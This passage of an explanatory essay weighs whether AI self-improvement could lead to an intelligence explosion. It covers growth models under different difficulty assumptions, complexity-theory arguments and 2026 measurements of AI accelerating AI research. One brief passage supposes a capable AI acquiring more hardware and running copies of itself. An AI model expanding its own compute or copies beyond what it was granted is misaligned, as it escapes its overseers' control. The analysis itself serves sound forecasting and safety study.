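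Naam's second post avoids that conflict by assuming that a mind of level 1 can build one of level 2. A reader, Paul Baumbart, plotted what would happen next, and for almost every kind of difficulty that grew faster than intelligence, the curve flattened out. One way to get this result is to give each mind the same working time and have it start its design from scratch. With quadratic difficulty, a mind of level I then builds one of level 2√I, and the levels are

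1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, …

They approach 4 but never reach it.

Gwern replies that an intelligence explosion does not have to continue forever to matter, because its importance depends on where it stops. In this version of the model, it stops at a mind four times as good at AI research as the whole team that began the process, which would still leave people far behind.

### When work accumulates

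The levels converge because each mind discards all the work earlier minds did. Real researchers start from existing designs, code and experimental results. The calculation below, which is not Naam's, keeps his assumption about difficulty but adds each mind's work to the work of earlier minds.

Let I be the current level of intelligence, and suppose that reaching it takes a total effort of I^p, counting all the work since the start. Effort arrives at rate I, so a mind twice as capable does twice as much work per day. Total effort therefore grows at the rate

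p·I^(p−1)·dI/dt = I,

and dividing both sides by p·I^(p−1) gives

dI/dt = I^(2−p)/p.

| Value of p | How I grows | Time for each doubling of I |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | To infinity in a finite time, on paper | 0.71 times the previous one |
| 1 | Exponentially | Same as the previous one |
| 2 | Linearly | 2 times the previous one |
| 3 | More and more slowly, but without limit | 4 times the previous one |

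If the difficulty is exponential, as Naam suspected it might be, total effort grows as e^I and dI/dt = I·e^(−I). If going from level 1 to 2 took a year, going from level 10 to 11 would take about 1,170 years. But growth would never stop, because each level takes a finite amount of work and the mind keeps working.

So quadratic difficulty does not limit how intelligent a mind can become. A mind that took a year to get from level 1 to level 2 would reach level 4 two years later and keep improving at the same rate. Naam is still right that there would be no runaway, because the growth would be linear.

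That conclusion assumes a fixed amount of hardware, so Gwern's point that a capable AI could acquire more hardware applies here too. If computing power doubled every year and effort rose in proportion, the mind's intelligence, I, would eventually double every year at p = 2 and grow by about 41% a year at p = 3. Even if the total effort needed to reach level I grew as e^I, the mind would gain about 0.7 of a level each year. But someone would have to keep paying for and building the computers.

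An AI could also use the extra hardware to run copies of itself. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, argues that running many agents in parallel mostly adds speed. They can solve many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. He admits to having less experimental data on this than he would like. If he is right, a million copies would supply much less than a million times the useful effort of one.

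The outcome therefore depends on p, and complexity theory doesn't give its value. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a similar threshold for software research. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which leads to better software. If the returns are high enough, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last; otherwise, each takes longer. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the returns are high enough, and argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on implausible growth assumptions.

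### Learning human behavior from data

Naam assumed that designing a mind was hard. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is computationally intractable. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy accepts that the mathematics is about a hard problem but argues that it is the wrong problem.

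In the theorem, a learner receives examples of situations paired with what people did in them. It has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, whose behavior is acceptable slightly more often than that of a program choosing at random. The required margin can be as small as 1/n^d, where n is the size of a situation's description and d is any fixed number.

Van Rooij and colleagues used a reduction from a problem that theorists already knew to be intractable. In that problem, a solver draws samples of inputs labeled 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the solver has to determine which. A fast learner would make this easy, because the solver could give it the samples and test the program it produced on new ones. If that program did noticeably better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist.

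Guerzhoy objects that the learner only had to work on human behavior, while the reduction gives it data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Those sources include cryptographic functions, which are designed to produce unpredictable output. A learner could be excellent at imitating people and useless on such data. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, and theorists have known similar results since the 1980s.

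He also shows that the same proof would apply to recognizing the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, although neural networks learned to do this well in 2012. It would even apply to telling dark pictures from bright ones.

A repaired proof would have to define human behavior mathematically and cover learners whose design happens to suit the data. Convolutional networks, for example, detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which helps them learn from photographs. Another possible argument for intractability is that people can encrypt messages by hand, and nobody could learn to predict the results. Guerzhoy answers that withholding the key from the learner makes the task impossible in an uninteresting way.

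Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behavior is learnable. But the theorem sets a very low bar, and today's language models clear it for written conversation, since their replies make sense far more often than random strings of letters.

### Training a network with three units

In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a theorem about a neural network with two hidden units that feed into one output unit. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and turns on if the total reaches a threshold. They proved that, given a list of inputs with the correct answers, it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds makes the network get every answer right.

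The proof translates another NP-complete problem into training data. Suppose a company wants to divide its staff into two teams so that every committee has members on both. Each person becomes an input that can be on or off, and the examples are:

- With everyone off, the right answer is yes.
- With one person on, the right answer is no.
- With exactly the members of one committee on, the right answer is yes.

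A few further examples force the network to output yes only when both hidden units turn on. Each person alone must therefore leave at least one unit off. People who leave the first unit off go on team 1, and everyone else goes on team 2. The first unit turns on when everyone is off, so anyone who alone leaves it off must have a negative weight. A committee made up only of such people would also leave it off, and the network would wrongly output no. The same is true of the second unit. So if the network gets every example right, no committee is entirely on one team.

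Engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights despite this theorem. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) stress in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* that the theorem describes the worst case and doesn't imply that the networks used in practice are hard to train. They write that the theorem is useful for showing that good weights can exist without any reliable way to find them.

The theorem also applies to getting a perfect score with a network of a fixed, tiny size. Engineers accept some errors, and they can make the network larger. With one hidden unit for each "yes" example, a network could memorize the answers, although it would do badly on new inputs. Modern units also respond gradually instead of switching on at a threshold, so a computer can calculate which way to adjust every weight to reduce the error slightly. This method, gradient descent, is not guaranteed to find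 the best weights, but it works well on large networks and real data, much as satisfiability solvers work well on formulas from industry.

### The argument from evolution

Another argument is that there are 2^L programs of L bits, so if a capable mind needs a long program and nothing guides the search for it, finding one takes time exponential in L. Evolution seems to be a counterexample because it produced human brains without foresight, but its success could be a selection effect. If only one planet in 10^30 ever produced intelligent life, a large enough universe would still contain some of these planets, and everyone who wondered about the question would live on one. Our existence would then be no evidence that the search is easy. In that case, engineers might have to copy the brain, because they could not expect their own search to be as lucky.

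Critics point to octopuses, dolphins and some birds, which are clever but not closely related to us. A selection effect can explain why our own ancestors were lucky, but not why these animals became clever, since we could have existed without that happening. Evolution probably reaches their level of intelligence fairly easily, so any extremely unlikely step must have come between animals like these and people. If that were the hard step, we would expect computers to recognize objects as well as an ape before they could play chess, which no ape can do. But computers learned chess long before they could recognize objects that well.

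The argument also overstates what engineers need to do. A superintelligence only has to be much more intelligent than people, so engineers don't have to find the most intelligent program of a given length, a task that may be intractable.

Recent progress weakens the argument further. One defender cited proving theorems as something AI could not do without copying the brain, but AI systems have since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. A defender could reply that language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and may have picked up part of evolution's solution from that writing. That would explain how they reached human level, but it would not guarantee that going far beyond it is equally easy. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go surpassed people without human games to copy, but only at those games.

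### AI systems that do AI research

AI companies have begun to measure how much their models help to build the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

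OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely between kinds of task, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models.

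Such gaps matter because the slowest part of the work limits the speed of the whole. If agents did 80% of the research instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, progress would be only five times as fast. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks.

Hours worked and tasks completed are also inputs to research and don't measure how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as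 in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

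If the figure is roughly right, AI's effect on research itself must be larger. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than twice as much research work, because the easiest ideas come first and AI help doesn't by itself supply more chips or data. This supports Naam's view that progress gets harder, but it also means AI has so far more than made up for the difficulty.

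The main disagreement is over whether that can continue. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) had argued in March that self-improvement is real but won't cause a sudden takeoff.

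Naam now agrees that AI is helping to improve itself, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If the strength of the feedback is 1/p in the formula above, then p is between 5 and 10, and with fixed hardware each doubling of intelligence would take between 16 and 512 times as long as the one before. He also wrote that he saw no sign of acceleration. METR's report, published about five weeks later, is evidence against that, though not directly against his estimate.

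Benchmarks can't easily settle the value of p. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. Computing power grew exponentially over that time, and the e^I version of the formula predicts steady gains from exponentially growing resources. But the index's units are arbitrary. If every few points correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model can finish, the same straight line describes exponential growth in task length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measurements are also becoming less reliable as models improve.

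Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes feedback that explodes, that only multiplies the speed of progress, and that soon fizzles. If the pace of progress at one company doubled once, that could be the start of any of the three. A second doubling that took less time than the first, without a matching increase in computing power, would be much stronger evidence of an explosion.
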